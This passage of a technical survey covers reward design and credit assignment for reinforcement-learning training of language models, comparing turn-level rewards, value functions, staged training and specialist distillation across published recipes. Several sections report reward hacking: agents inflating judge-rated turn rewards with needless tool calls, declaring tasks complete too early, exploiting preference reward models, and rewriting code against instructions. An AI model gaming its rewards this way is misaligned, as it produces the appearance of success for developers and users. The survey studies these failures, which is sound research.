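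Over many attempts these errors tend to cancel, because wrong edits occur more often in attempts that fail. This takes more samples when attempts are long and mix good turns with bad ones. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to edit film trailers. On the longest type of task, which took the untrained model 87 turns on average, a judge model rated 17% of the turns as good and 36% as bad. On the three shorter types, good turns far outnumbered bad ones. GRPO with only a final reward raised scores by at least 0.15 on each of the shorter types but by only 0.05 on the longest. The mix of good and bad turns probably explains the smaller gain, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

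### Estimating value along the way

PPO's value function gives different tokens different credit. The usual formula is generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

$$A_k = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{k+l}, \qquad \delta_k = r_k + \gamma V_{k+1} - V_k$$

$V_k$ is the future reward predicted just before token $k$, and $r_k$ is the reward at that token. The term $\delta_k$ measures how much the expected total reward rose after token $k$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later $\delta$ terms count toward the credit of earlier tokens. At $\lambda = 0$, the credit for token $k$ is $\delta_k$ alone, which depends on later tokens only through the next prediction, $V_{k+1}$. At $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, the credit is the total reward received from token $k$ onward minus $V_k$.

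The test and preference rewards are usually added at the last token, while the KL penalty reduces $r_k$ at every token, as in WebGPT. The value function therefore learns to predict future KL penalties as well, and a token is also penalized for later divergence that it leads to. When the KL penalty is in the loss, as in GRPO, each token is penalized only for its own divergence.

Counting every token as a step makes credit fade quickly. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and $\gamma = 1$, a surprise 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its size. The value function can still carry the news back, but only if its predictions are good. The alternative is to treat a whole turn as one step:

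$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the prediction at the start of turn $t$, and $\gamma = 1$. Suppose the value function predicts a total reward of 0.50 at the start of the repair, 0.65 after the assistant reads the file and 0.45 after the bad test report. The actual total is 0.90. The expected total therefore changes by 0.15, −0.20 and 0.45 over the three turns, and with $\lambda = 0.8$ the advantages are 0.28, 0.16 and 0.45.

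The wrong edit gets the least credit, but its advantage is still positive because a good recovery followed. It would turn negative only with $\lambda$ below about 0.44. If the predictions were exact, later surprises would average to zero over many attempts, so a high $\lambda$ would add noise without systematically favouring wrong edits. A low $\lambda$ reduces that noise but makes the update depend more on the predictions.

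#### ArCHer

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains at two levels, turns and tokens. A value function learns from whole turns, including turns that older versions of the policy produced. Within each turn, the tokens are trained much as in RLHF, with the turn's estimated advantage in place of the reward model's score. The value function therefore passes reward information back one turn at a time instead of one token at a time. In a worst-case analysis, a token-level value function makes errors $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times as large as a turn-level one, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, the errors are 7.6 times as large.

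One test was Twenty Questions, in which a small GPT-2 model had to guess a hidden word and lost a point for each question. ArCHer reached an average score of −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working with turns, because ArCHer also reuses old attempts that PPO throws away.

#### Long tasks with tools

In October 2026, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, returned to the idea with larger models and longer tasks. They examined a value function trained on a search agent and found that, in the median attempt, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in its predictions. They therefore used GAE over turns, then adjusted the credit of individual tokens:

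$$A_{t,i} = A_t + \beta\,(a_{t,i} - \bar a_t)$$

Here $a_{t,i}$ is a GAE estimate for token $i$ that stops at the end of the turn, $\bar a_t$ is its average over the turn, and $\beta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The tokens' advantages still average to $A_t$, but a wrong index in an edit can get a lower advantage than the harmless tokens around it. The method also computes PPO's probability ratio for the whole turn instead of for each token.

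The table shows the percentage of questions a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered correctly in one attempt. BrowseComp-Plus tests long searches through a fixed collection of documents, and GAIA contains general research questions. Training used only a final reward.

| Training method | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 24.9 |
| GRPO | 39.3 | 33.9 |
| PPO with GAE over tokens | 40.9 | 31.7 |
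| New method, same credit for all tokens in a turn | 41.8 | 34.2 |
| New method, ratio for each token | 45.7 | 36.4 |
| New method, complete | 48.1 | 39.5 |

Giving each turn its own credit was only slightly better than PPO on BrowseComp-Plus. Most of the gain appeared when tokens within a turn could also receive different credit. Ren and colleagues ran each variant once and reported its best checkpoint, so the one-point difference is weak evidence, but the nine-point lead over GRPO is stronger evidence.

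### Rewards for individual turns

Some environments show directly how each turn changed the situation. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to act as a caregiver for simulated dementia patients. In a typical scenario, the patient is wrong about what day it is or misremembers taking a pill, and the caregiver has to get them to take medication or eat a meal without upsetting them. Another language model, DemMA, plays the patient and labels the patient's behaviour after every turn. Fixed rules convert these labels into levels of distress and resistance from 0 to 3, and each turn is rewarded by the amount each level drops. If the patient is crying (level 3) before the caregiver speaks and only frowning (level 1) afterwards, the turn gets a distress reward of 2.

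A judge model also scores each finished conversation on progress with the task, the caregiver's manner and the patient's final state. These scores resemble a preference reward, but they come from a language model applying written criteria, not from people's choices.

The training method, T²-GRPO, extends GDPO's separate treatment of rewards to turns, but uses evenly spaced ranks instead of standardised scores, as G3PO does. The highest reward in a group of conversations gets 1, the lowest gets −1, and tied rewards get the average of their ranks. A turn's reward is ranked only against rewards at the same turn in other conversations from the same scenario. The turn's advantage is the sum of all the ranks for the whole conversation and for that turn.

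Ranking suits rewards that are usually zero. If one of ten conversations improves by 1 at some turn and the rest don't change, standardising gives each of the other nine an advantage of −0.33, while ranking gives each −0.11. Ranking therefore reduces the penalty for a turn with no change but doesn't remove it.

#### The repair under both kinds of reward

The same method works for the three-turn repair, with the change in the share of passing tests as the turn reward. This attempt's test result ties for the best of four and contributes 0.67, and its preference score ranks second and contributes 0.33, so the trajectory advantage is 1. Suppose all four attempts began by reading the file. In the second turn, A fixed the function while C and D left the number of passing tests unchanged, so this attempt's wrong edit ranks last. In the third turn, only this attempt increased its share of passing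 tests.

| Turn | Change in tests passed | GRPO, final reward only | Value function over turns, final reward only | Turn and trajectory ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | 0 | 1.31 | 0.28 | 1 |
| Wrong edit | −0.25 | 1.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Correct and explain | +0.75 | 1.31 | 0.45 | 2 |

The columns use different scales, so values can only be compared within a column. With turn rewards, the penalty for the wrong edit cancels its share of the final success, and the correction gets twice as much credit as reading the file. Reading the file passes no tests, so all of its credit comes from the final result. The preference score still counts equally toward all three turns, although the user's opinion of the explanation depends mostly on the last turn.

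Turn ranks depend only on the immediate change. A caregiver who briefly upsets a patient by mentioning medication, then calms them, loses turn credit for mentioning it, even though that step may have been necessary. Song and colleagues describe their turn rewards as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged, but they acknowledge that ranking makes this only approximate. The potential also isn't reset to zero at the end of the conversation, so even the unranked rewards favour conversations that end calmly.

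#### Safety and results

T²-GRPO handles safety separately. A judge looks for serious violations, such as agreeing that a patient should take a second dose. If it finds one, every token the caregiver wrote in that conversation gets an advantage of −16 and all other scores are ignored. Advantages in a safe conversation can't go below −5, so no amount of good care makes up for a violation. A KL penalty in the loss keeps the model close to a version fine-tuned on caregiver dialogues.

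Song and colleagues tested the models on 200 new scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 scored the quality of care and of the dialogue from 0 to 1.

| Training method | Care | Dialogue | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.67 | 0.70 | 11.5% |
| GDPO | 0.74 | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with turn rewards | 0.78 | 0.75 | 7.1% |
| GDPO with turn rewards and ranks | 0.82 | 0.83 | 6.8% |
| T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 0.83 | 2.1% |

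Turn rewards and ranks both improved care, and the safety rule accounted for most of the drop in violations. Ten caregivers and other experts compared 400 pairs of responses and consistently preferred those from T²-GRPO. Their majority preference matched the one derived from Claude's scores in 81% of pairs.

However, training and testing used the same simulated patient. Experts who read a sample of its turns agreed with its distress label 79% of the time and its resistance label 81% of the time. Some turns therefore earned credit for changes that a person wouldn't have seen, and a policy could learn to produce the labels without calming anyone.

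### Faster learning or new targets

Critics of turn rewards object that every extra reward adds noise and gives the policy another number to raise without doing the task. The best evidence in their favour comes from long searches. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained models that could make up to 60 tool calls per question. After each call, a frozen copy of the starting model estimates how likely the correct answer is, given everything found so far. If $d_t$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant, then the call that moves it to $d_{t+1}$ earns

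$$\delta_t = \log\frac{d_t}{d_{t+1}}$$

Halving the gap earns a reward of about 0.69, and a search that finds nothing useful earns roughly zero. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are summed, so adding needless searches doesn't increase the total. In training, each call also received some credit for the progress made by the next two, because a search often helps only when the model opens a page.

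On BrowseComp-Plus, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 35.6%, compared with 30.0% for GRPO, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 42.6%, compared with 36.4%. The larger model scored higher after 160 training steps than its GRPO counterpart did after 200. But putting too much weight on the turn rewards cut the smaller model's score to 31.1%, and giving calls credit for progress too far ahead cut it to 28.9%, below GRPO. Each of these figures comes from a single run.

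Turn rewards also seem to matter more as tasks get longer. When *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) removed them from a search system, performance fell by an average of 3.9% on questions that needed one fact and 15.2% on questions that needed several.

The trailer-editing experiment gives evidence both for and against rewarding individual turns. Zhao and colleagues added a judge model's rating of each turn to the final reward. With a fixed weight on the ratings, the model kept inspecting footage and calling tools until 44.1% of its attempts ran out of budget. The ratings kept rising while the quality of the finished edits fell, and the overall score was 0.334. With the final reward alone, 0.3% of attempts ran out of budget and the score was 0.413. When they reduced the weight to zero partway through training, the score rose to 0.447. Most of the improvement over the final reward alone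 came from the longest tasks, where the score was 0.293 rather than 0.201.

A turn reward can do harm even if the agent doesn't exploit it. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained an airline customer service agent and at first gave it a reward of 0.3 for every lookup that only read data. The agent completed 54% of test conversations, compared with 68% when trained on the final reward alone and 58% before training. Lookups were equally common in successes and failures, so rewarding them didn't favor better attempts. This explains only part of the gap, since Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of it to a lower learning rate. After they stopped rewarding lookups and made other corrections, the agent completed 69.5%, or three more of the 200 conversations than with the final reward alone.

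The effect also depends on the algorithm. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared PPO with RLOO in a text game that an untrained model won 29% of the time. RLOO, like GRPO, compares attempts with one another.

| Frequency of reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end, after about ten steps | 41% | 35% |
| About every three steps | 29% | 55% |
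| Nearly every step | 58% | 55% |

The intermediate schedule eliminated PPO's gain but gave RLOO one of its best results, so a failure with one algorithm doesn't show that the rewards themselves are bad.

A final reward alone doesn't prevent exploitation either. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), agents navigating screens learned to declare the task complete too early. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a judge that can use tools and rewards tool use only when the judge's final verdict is correct. Without that condition the judge searched too much, and with only a final reward it searched too little.

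A value function over turns avoids some of these problems because it adds no new reward, although its predictions can be wrong. On BrowseComp-Plus, the complete method of Ren and colleagues beat their own GRPO baseline by 8.7 points with a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 5.6 points for *TRACE*. The training setups differed, so these gains don't show which method is better, but they do show that credit can be assigned more finely without extra rewards.

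Scoring the whole conversation may be safer for the preference reward. *TRACE* needs a known answer and the repair needs tests, but nothing comparable shows how much each turn contributed to a user's opinion. Scoring each turn with a preference model would also give the policy more chances to exploit the model's errors, though scoring whole conversations doesn't remove those errors. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), multi-turn training against a preference model kept raising the model's score after performance on a separate evaluation had begun to fall. The policy had learned some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once.

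## Splitting the rewards across tasks and training stages

A developer can train a model with both kinds of reward but use only one to score each reply. For example, tests can score the model's bug fixes, while a reward model scores its answers to requests for advice. The two kinds of prompt can be mixed together or used in successive stages of training. Developers of several large open models have published recipes that do this.

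### One reward per prompt

Suppose prompts of type $k$ make up a share $p_k$ of the training data, come from a collection $D_k$ and earn a reward $r_k$. Leaving out the KL penalty, training on a mixture maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_k p_k\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_k(x,y)\big]$$

Each reply has only one reward, so nobody has to decide how many preference points a passed test is worth. With GRPO, the rewards don't need similar scales across prompts either, because it subtracts each prompt's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying every preference score by ten therefore changes nothing. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so scale matters. A reward model whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 would then produce updates about four times as large as a test that half the answers pass.

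The shares $p_k$ now act as the weight, but the effective shares can drift during training. Under GRPO, a coding prompt provides no learning signal if all its answers pass or all fail. This rarely happens with chat prompts, because preference scores almost never tie. Suppose a batch has 100 coding prompts and 100 chat prompts, and 70 of the coding prompts have answers that all pass or all fail. Coding prompts make up half the batch but only 30 of the 130 prompts that still affect the model, or 23%.

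Training on one kind of prompt can worsen replies to the other because the same parameters produce both, even though the best way to fix a function doesn't restrict the best way to give advice. If $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of expected reward on tasks $A$ and $B$, a small update $\eta\, g_A$ changes the expected reward on task $B$ by about $\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$. When this product is negative, improving $A$ makes $B$ worse. If the tasks are trained together, updates on $B$'s prompts can repair the loss. If $A$ is trained in a later stage without those prompts, only a KL penalty toward the earlier model limits the loss, and the model can forget what it learned before.

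Separate rewards also mean that a bug fix scored only by tests gets no credit for a clear explanation. The developer has to hope that the model learns to explain things on chat prompts and then does the same when it fixes bugs.

### Preference training before verifiable rewards

The Allen Institute's *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) is an early open example of training in stages. The models went through supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO on preference pairs, and finally reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and instructions for which a program can check the response. The last stage used only these verifiable rewards because adding a reward model's scores had given noisier results. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores after each stage. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two replies, with a correction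 for length. The safety score is the average of six tests.

| Measure | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| MATH (harder problems) | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

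Verifiable rewards improved the skills they targeted without lowering the chat win rate. But preference training improved mathematics more, adding 8.1 points on GSM8K compared with 3.3 from verifiable rewards. The preference training prompts included tens of thousands of mathematics problems, so this stage trained more than style.

Preference training caused more than three quarters of the 8-billion-parameter model's drop in safety. It also lowered the safety score by 5.4 points at 70 billion parameters and 2.2 at 405 billion, while verifiable rewards lowered the score by 0.7 at 70 billion and raised it by 1.2 at 405 billion. The 1.7 points that the 8-billion-parameter model lost in the last stage, which used verifiable rewards, are therefore weak evidence that such rewards make models less safe.

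The benefit of the last stage also varied. At 70 billion parameters, the GSM8K score stayed at 93.5. At 405 billion, preference training had cut the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and verifiable rewards then raised it to 67.3. Lambert and colleagues used synthetic preference pairs and measured chat quality with an AI judge, so the win rates are only indirect evidence of what people prefer.

### DeepSeek-R1: checkable tasks first

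Two months later, DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a recipe that focused mostly on checkable tasks and added preferences last. The first experiment used GRPO to train a pretrained model on mathematics, programming and logic problems, without supervised fine-tuning or a preference reward. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for following a required format. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME competition. However, its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the reward penalised neither problem. It was also weak at writing and open-ended questions.

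To fix this, they built DeepSeek-R1 in four stages:

1. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions, after annotators and a language model had rewritten them in a more conversational style. This is known as a cold start.
2. They ran reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for the share of words in the reasoning that were in the right language.
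3. They had this model write many new solutions, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the pretrained model again on about 600,000 of these and 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation.
4. They ran reinforcement learning on a mixture, with rule-based rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests.

Guo and colleagues used one reward per prompt, except for the language reward, which they added to the reward for every prompt. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept the language consistent throughout training, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. They accepted the lower coding scores because people find reasoning in a single language easier to read.

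Guo and colleagues also split the general requests between two rewards, scoring replies to some prompts for helpfulness and replies to others for safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well. The helpfulness labels came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged each pair of replies four times with the order shuffled. They kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and made sure the chosen and rejected replies were similar in length overall.

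#### Why preferences came last

The final stage ran for 1,700 steps but included general requests and their preference rewards only in the last 400. Guo and colleagues had found that longer training on the learned reward led to reward hacking. When they trained with the helpfulness model, its score kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. For the same reason, they used no learned reward model on reasoning problems. The stages are therefore ordered by how far each reward can be trusted, with thousands of steps of training on rule-based rewards before a few hundred on a learned reward that the model could exploit.

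The table shows how the model changed. ArenaHard is another chat benchmark with an AI judge, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Cold start | Reasoning rewards | Second fine-tuning | Final mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
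| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

Training on reasoning rewards after the cold start raised AIME by 15 points but had little effect on the chat benchmarks, and ArenaHard fell. The final mixture raised AlpacaEval 2 by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7. Preference rewards probably account for most of these gains, although the table doesn't include results for the model just before those rewards were added. The ArenaHard gain should also count for less because DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the helpfulness pairs using ArenaHard's judging prompt.

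Performance in mathematics and programming did not decline in the final stage, which still included tasks with rule-based rewards. But the readable model never matched R1-Zero's score on GPQA Diamond. Lambert notes that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed much the same recipe.

### Meta's comparison of orders and mixtures

Neither recipe includes a run with the stages reversed. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with each reward alone, with one after the other in both orders, and with the two mixed. They used an online form of DPO, in which the current model writes new answers at every step and learns by comparing a better one with a worse one.

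For mathematics problems, each DPO training pair was a correct and an incorrect answer according to the Math-Verify checker. For requests that real users had sent to ChatGPT, the pair was the answers that a learned reward model scored highest and lowest. DPO depends only on which answer is better, so the two rewards' different scales didn't matter. About half of the mathematics problems gave no usable pair because the answers were all right or all wrong, so the mixture contained two mathematics problems for every chat request.

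| Training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both at once | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

MATH-500 and AMC23 are sets of mathematics problems, and GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks. Training on chat alone made the model clearly worse at mathematics than before any training. Training on mathematics alone made it slightly better at chat.

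The order of the stages made a large difference. When the chat stage came after the mathematics stage, it lowered the MATH-500 score from 58.7 to 33.3, below its level before either stage. In the opposite order, the mathematics stage raised MATH-500 from 35.0 to 54.7, and the chat scores also rose. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat scores rose because the chat benchmarks contain mathematics and programming questions.

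The mixture came within 1.4 points of the mathematics specialist on MATH-500, a gap about the size of the measurement error. It beat the chat specialist on ArenaHard by more than the error and on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.8 points, though the second difference is less certain. A developer who wants both skills from a single run therefore loses little by mixing.

The chat scores are harder to compare because the runs used different amounts of data. The chat-only model trained on 1,000 requests, while the model trained on mathematics first used 100,000 in its chat stage. The extra data could explain why the second model reached 78.8 on AlpacaEval 2. The longer chat training also gave it more opportunity to forget mathematics.

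DeepSeek-R1's training also ended with a learned preference reward, yet its AIME score rose slightly in the last stage. That stage still included reasoning problems and used the preference reward for only 400 steps. Keeping checkable problems in the training mixture may therefore matter more than which reward comes last.

### How 2026 recipes divide the work

Nvidia reached a similar conclusion about mixing. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a main training stage that used 21 environments at once, covering mathematics, programming, safety, chat, long documents and tool use. Training on a single environment severely lowered scores on other benchmarks, whereas training on all of them gave steady gains. Before this stage, Nvidia removed prompts that the model already answered correctly every time and ordered the rest by difficulty.

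Two more stages followed. The first trained the model to resolve software issues in real code repositories, with a pass/fail reward from tests. These attempts take much longer than answers to mathematics problems, so including them in the main stage would have slowed everything else down. The second stage was RLHF alone, scored by a generative reward model. In Meta's experiment, ending on a preference reward alone erased mathematical skill. Nvidia's main stage had already included the same kind of reward, so its final stage may have had less left to change.

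*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) trains a model on one domain after another but combines three domains in a shared stage. About 55% of the prompts in that stage were multiple-choice science questions, 30% were office tasks with tools, and 15% asked for output in a set structure. The developers saw no loss on any benchmark from combining them. The three domains also had similar answer lengths and checking times, so fast tasks didn't have to wait for slow ones. The choice of which tasks share a stage can therefore depend on computing efficiency as much as on conflict between skills.

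Some developers leave the preference reward out of reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final stage that used only verifiable rewards. Every prompt in that stage had a clear programmatic check, so a reward model could only have added noise. That reasoning holds for the training prompts, but users will also send the model requests that no program can check.

In *Step 3.5 Flash*, StepFun used rules to check logic, programming and instruction following, and a language model to check answers in science and mathematics. When training an internal model, checking answers with a language model gave results 2.0% better on average over 450 training steps than checking them with the Math-Verify rules. In each round, the model being trained wrote 16 answers to each of 256 reasoning prompts, but 8 answers to each of 512 preference prompts and each of 128 tool-use prompts.

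### Training specialists and merging them

StepFun's recipe also avoids training one model on everything at once. The developers argue that a single generalist often loses depth in some domains, and that maintaining many models costs too much. They start from one fine-tuned model and use reinforcement learning to turn copies of it into specialists. The specialists then write solutions, the developers discard those with faults such as mixed languages or needlessly long reasoning, and a single student model learns to imitate the rest. This is a form of distillation, which means training a student to reproduce a teacher's outputs or probabilities. The student then goes through further reinforcement learning.

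*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage of its previous model with distillation from more than ten specialist models. For tasks without a checkable answer, the policy itself served as the judge and was trained on both judging and answering. DeepSeek needed only a small set of human annotations for this, so the preference reward depends heavily on the model's own reasoning about rubrics.

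In this method, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teachers assess them. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_i\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_i$ is teacher $i$ and $w_i$ is that teacher's weight. In practice, the student learns from the teacher that suits the task, such as the programming specialist for a programming problem.

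Nvidia used the same idea in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), with an advantage for each token the student writes:

$$A_t = \log \pi_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is SDPO's formula with a separate specialist as the teacher, in place of the model itself after it has read a test report.

Distillation removes the remaining problem of scale because the student learns from the teachers' token probabilities, which are comparable even if one teacher was trained on test results and another on preference scores. The student also gets a signal at every token instead of a single reward at the end of the response.

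DeepSeek and Nvidia compute the signal differently. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that using only the token the student wrote makes the updates noisy and often unstable, so DeepSeek compares the probabilities of every token in a vocabulary of more than 100,000. Nvidia uses only the written token, with PPO's clipping, and found no benefit from sampling more than one answer per prompt.

#### Nvidia's teachers

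Nvidia merged its specialists in two rounds. After the first round, some new teachers started from the improved student, and the second round combined them with the earlier ones. Most teachers relied on demonstrations or checks. The software teacher's reward came from hidden tests. A safety teacher learned to ignore malicious instructions planted in documents, and a program checked whether it had made the tool call the attacker wanted. So environment rewards can also train safe behaviour, provided that a program can detect violations.

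The chat teacher went through several rounds of RLHF. After each round, Nvidia looked for weaknesses in the teacher's replies and collected data to address them. It had noticed that larger policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in smaller reward models, so it trained a bigger generative reward model for this teacher. Because the RLHF is done on a separate model, a failed round doesn't damage the main model's programming or mathematics.

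Specialisation brought large gains in reasoning. On Apex Shortlist, a set of hard mathematics problems, the student scored 68.9 and the reasoning teacher 85.4. Fine-tuning had already made that teacher strong in science and mathematics, so its reinforcement learning concentrated on subjects such as the humanities and sociology. The training still improved every domain, which shows that training on one task can improve performance on others as well as harm it.

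At first, merging by distillation gave poor results when Nvidia had trained the teacher on very different examples from the student. According to the developers, the student's answers were unlike the teacher's training examples, so the teacher's token probabilities were a poor guide. They therefore briefly fine-tuned the student on some of the teacher's training data before distillation, so that it would write answers the teacher could assess. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that this caused little loss in other domains, which distillation then recovered.

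#### When a prompt belongs to two teachers

A bug fix with an explanation could go to either the programming teacher or the chat teacher. If the student learns from both on the same prompt, with weights that add up to 1, the policy with the lowest loss is proportional to the product $\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i}$. Suppose each teacher is the best policy for its own reward $r_i$, with the same reference model and KL coefficient $\beta$. Substituting the formula for such a policy gives

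$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

Training on a weighted sum of the two rewards is meant to produce exactly this policy. Again, the developer has to choose how much a passed test counts relative to a better explanation, and the scales of the original rewards matter.

Sending the prompt only to the programming teacher avoids the choice, but the explanation will be only as good as that teacher's. One remedy is to train the specialist teacher on both kinds of prompt. Nvidia did this with its teacher for instruction following and factual accuracy, mixing RLHF prompts into training that otherwise rewarded following instructions and admitting uncertainty. Nvidia reports that the added prompts helped keep the teacher's replies helpful and well written.

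## Effects on the quality of what the model writes

Good writing has several qualities, and a reply can improve in one while getting worse in another. The table applies seven of these qualities to the repair of the median function.

| Quality | Question about the repair | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the function return 2.5 for 1, 2, 3, 4? | Share of outputs that pass tests or match a reference answer |
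| Human preference | Would a user choose this reply over another? | Win rate in side-by-side comparisons |
| Readability | Can the user follow the code and the explanation? | Readers' ratings, or stand-ins such as the size of an edit |
| Length | How much does the user have to read? | Tokens per reply |
| Variety | Do repeated attempts take different approaches? | Spread of styles across outputs, or share of problems solved in many attempts |
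| Factual reliability | Are the assistant's statements about Python true? | Accuracy on factual questions, and how well confidence matches accuracy |
| Admitting ignorance | Does the assistant say so when it can't know what the user wants? | Share of unanswerable questions the model declines |

Correctness and human preference each improve mostly when training rewards them, as Meta's comparison of chat and mathematics training showed. HERO and G3PO outperformed training on the verifier alone, but their learned scores measured the quality of reasoning more than what people prefer. Other qualities of the writing are harder to predict because developers seldom reward them directly.

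### VARL: correct solutions that look human

A bug fix that replaces a whole function may pass every test, but the programmer then has to review unfamiliar code. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, address this with a method called VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), which rewards correct solutions for resembling human ones. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that a person wrote a given solution. The policy's reward is

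$$r(x,y) = v(x,y)\, D\big(\phi(y), x\big)$$

Here $v$ is 1 if the solution passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the discriminator's estimate. The function $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input, such as the code without the reasoning that led to it. A failing solution gets zero reward however human it looks, so correctness takes priority without the developer having to choose a weight.

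The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy. If it were perfect, its estimate for a solution with features $z$ would be

$$D^*(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)}$$

where $\rho(z)$ is the share of human solutions with those features and $\pi(z)$ is their share among the policy's passing solutions. Suppose 10% of human fixes rewrite the whole function, but 80% of the policy's passing fixes do. A rewrite then earns $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11, and a small edit earns $0.9/1.1$, or about 0.82. If the policy went too far and made only small edits, they would earn 0.47, while a rare rewrite would earn nearly 1. The reward therefore pushes the policy toward the human mix of styles instead of toward one favourite style.

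A demonstration is something a person wrote, whereas a preference records which of two outputs a person liked better. A model that imitates demonstrations can pick up habits that readers dislike, and the discriminator does not reward it for improving on the human fix. But demonstrations show how varied human work is, which a single preference score cannot represent.

#### Bug fixes

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 22,000 faulty programs from programming competitions, each paired with a person's fix, and tested it on 500 others. They measured correctness with tests and counted how many tokens each fix inserted or deleted. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone did, and its edits were close in size to those in the human fixes. The model trained only on tests usually rewrote the program, despite an instruction in the prompt not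 to.

Supervised fine-tuning on the human fixes produced small edits but little gain in accuracy, as did training on the discriminator's score without the tests. A model can apparently learn the size of a human edit from examples more easily than why the edit works. However, edit size is only an indirect measure of readability, and nobody asked programmers which fixes they preferred.

#### Stories

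In the second task, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters learned from 25,000 writing prompts and popular human stories from Reddit. No program can verify that a story is good, so a Gemini model compared each generated story with the human one, and the result replaced $v$. This reward is much closer to a preference score than to an environment reward, though it came from a language model. The experiment therefore compares a preference-like reward with and without human demonstrations.

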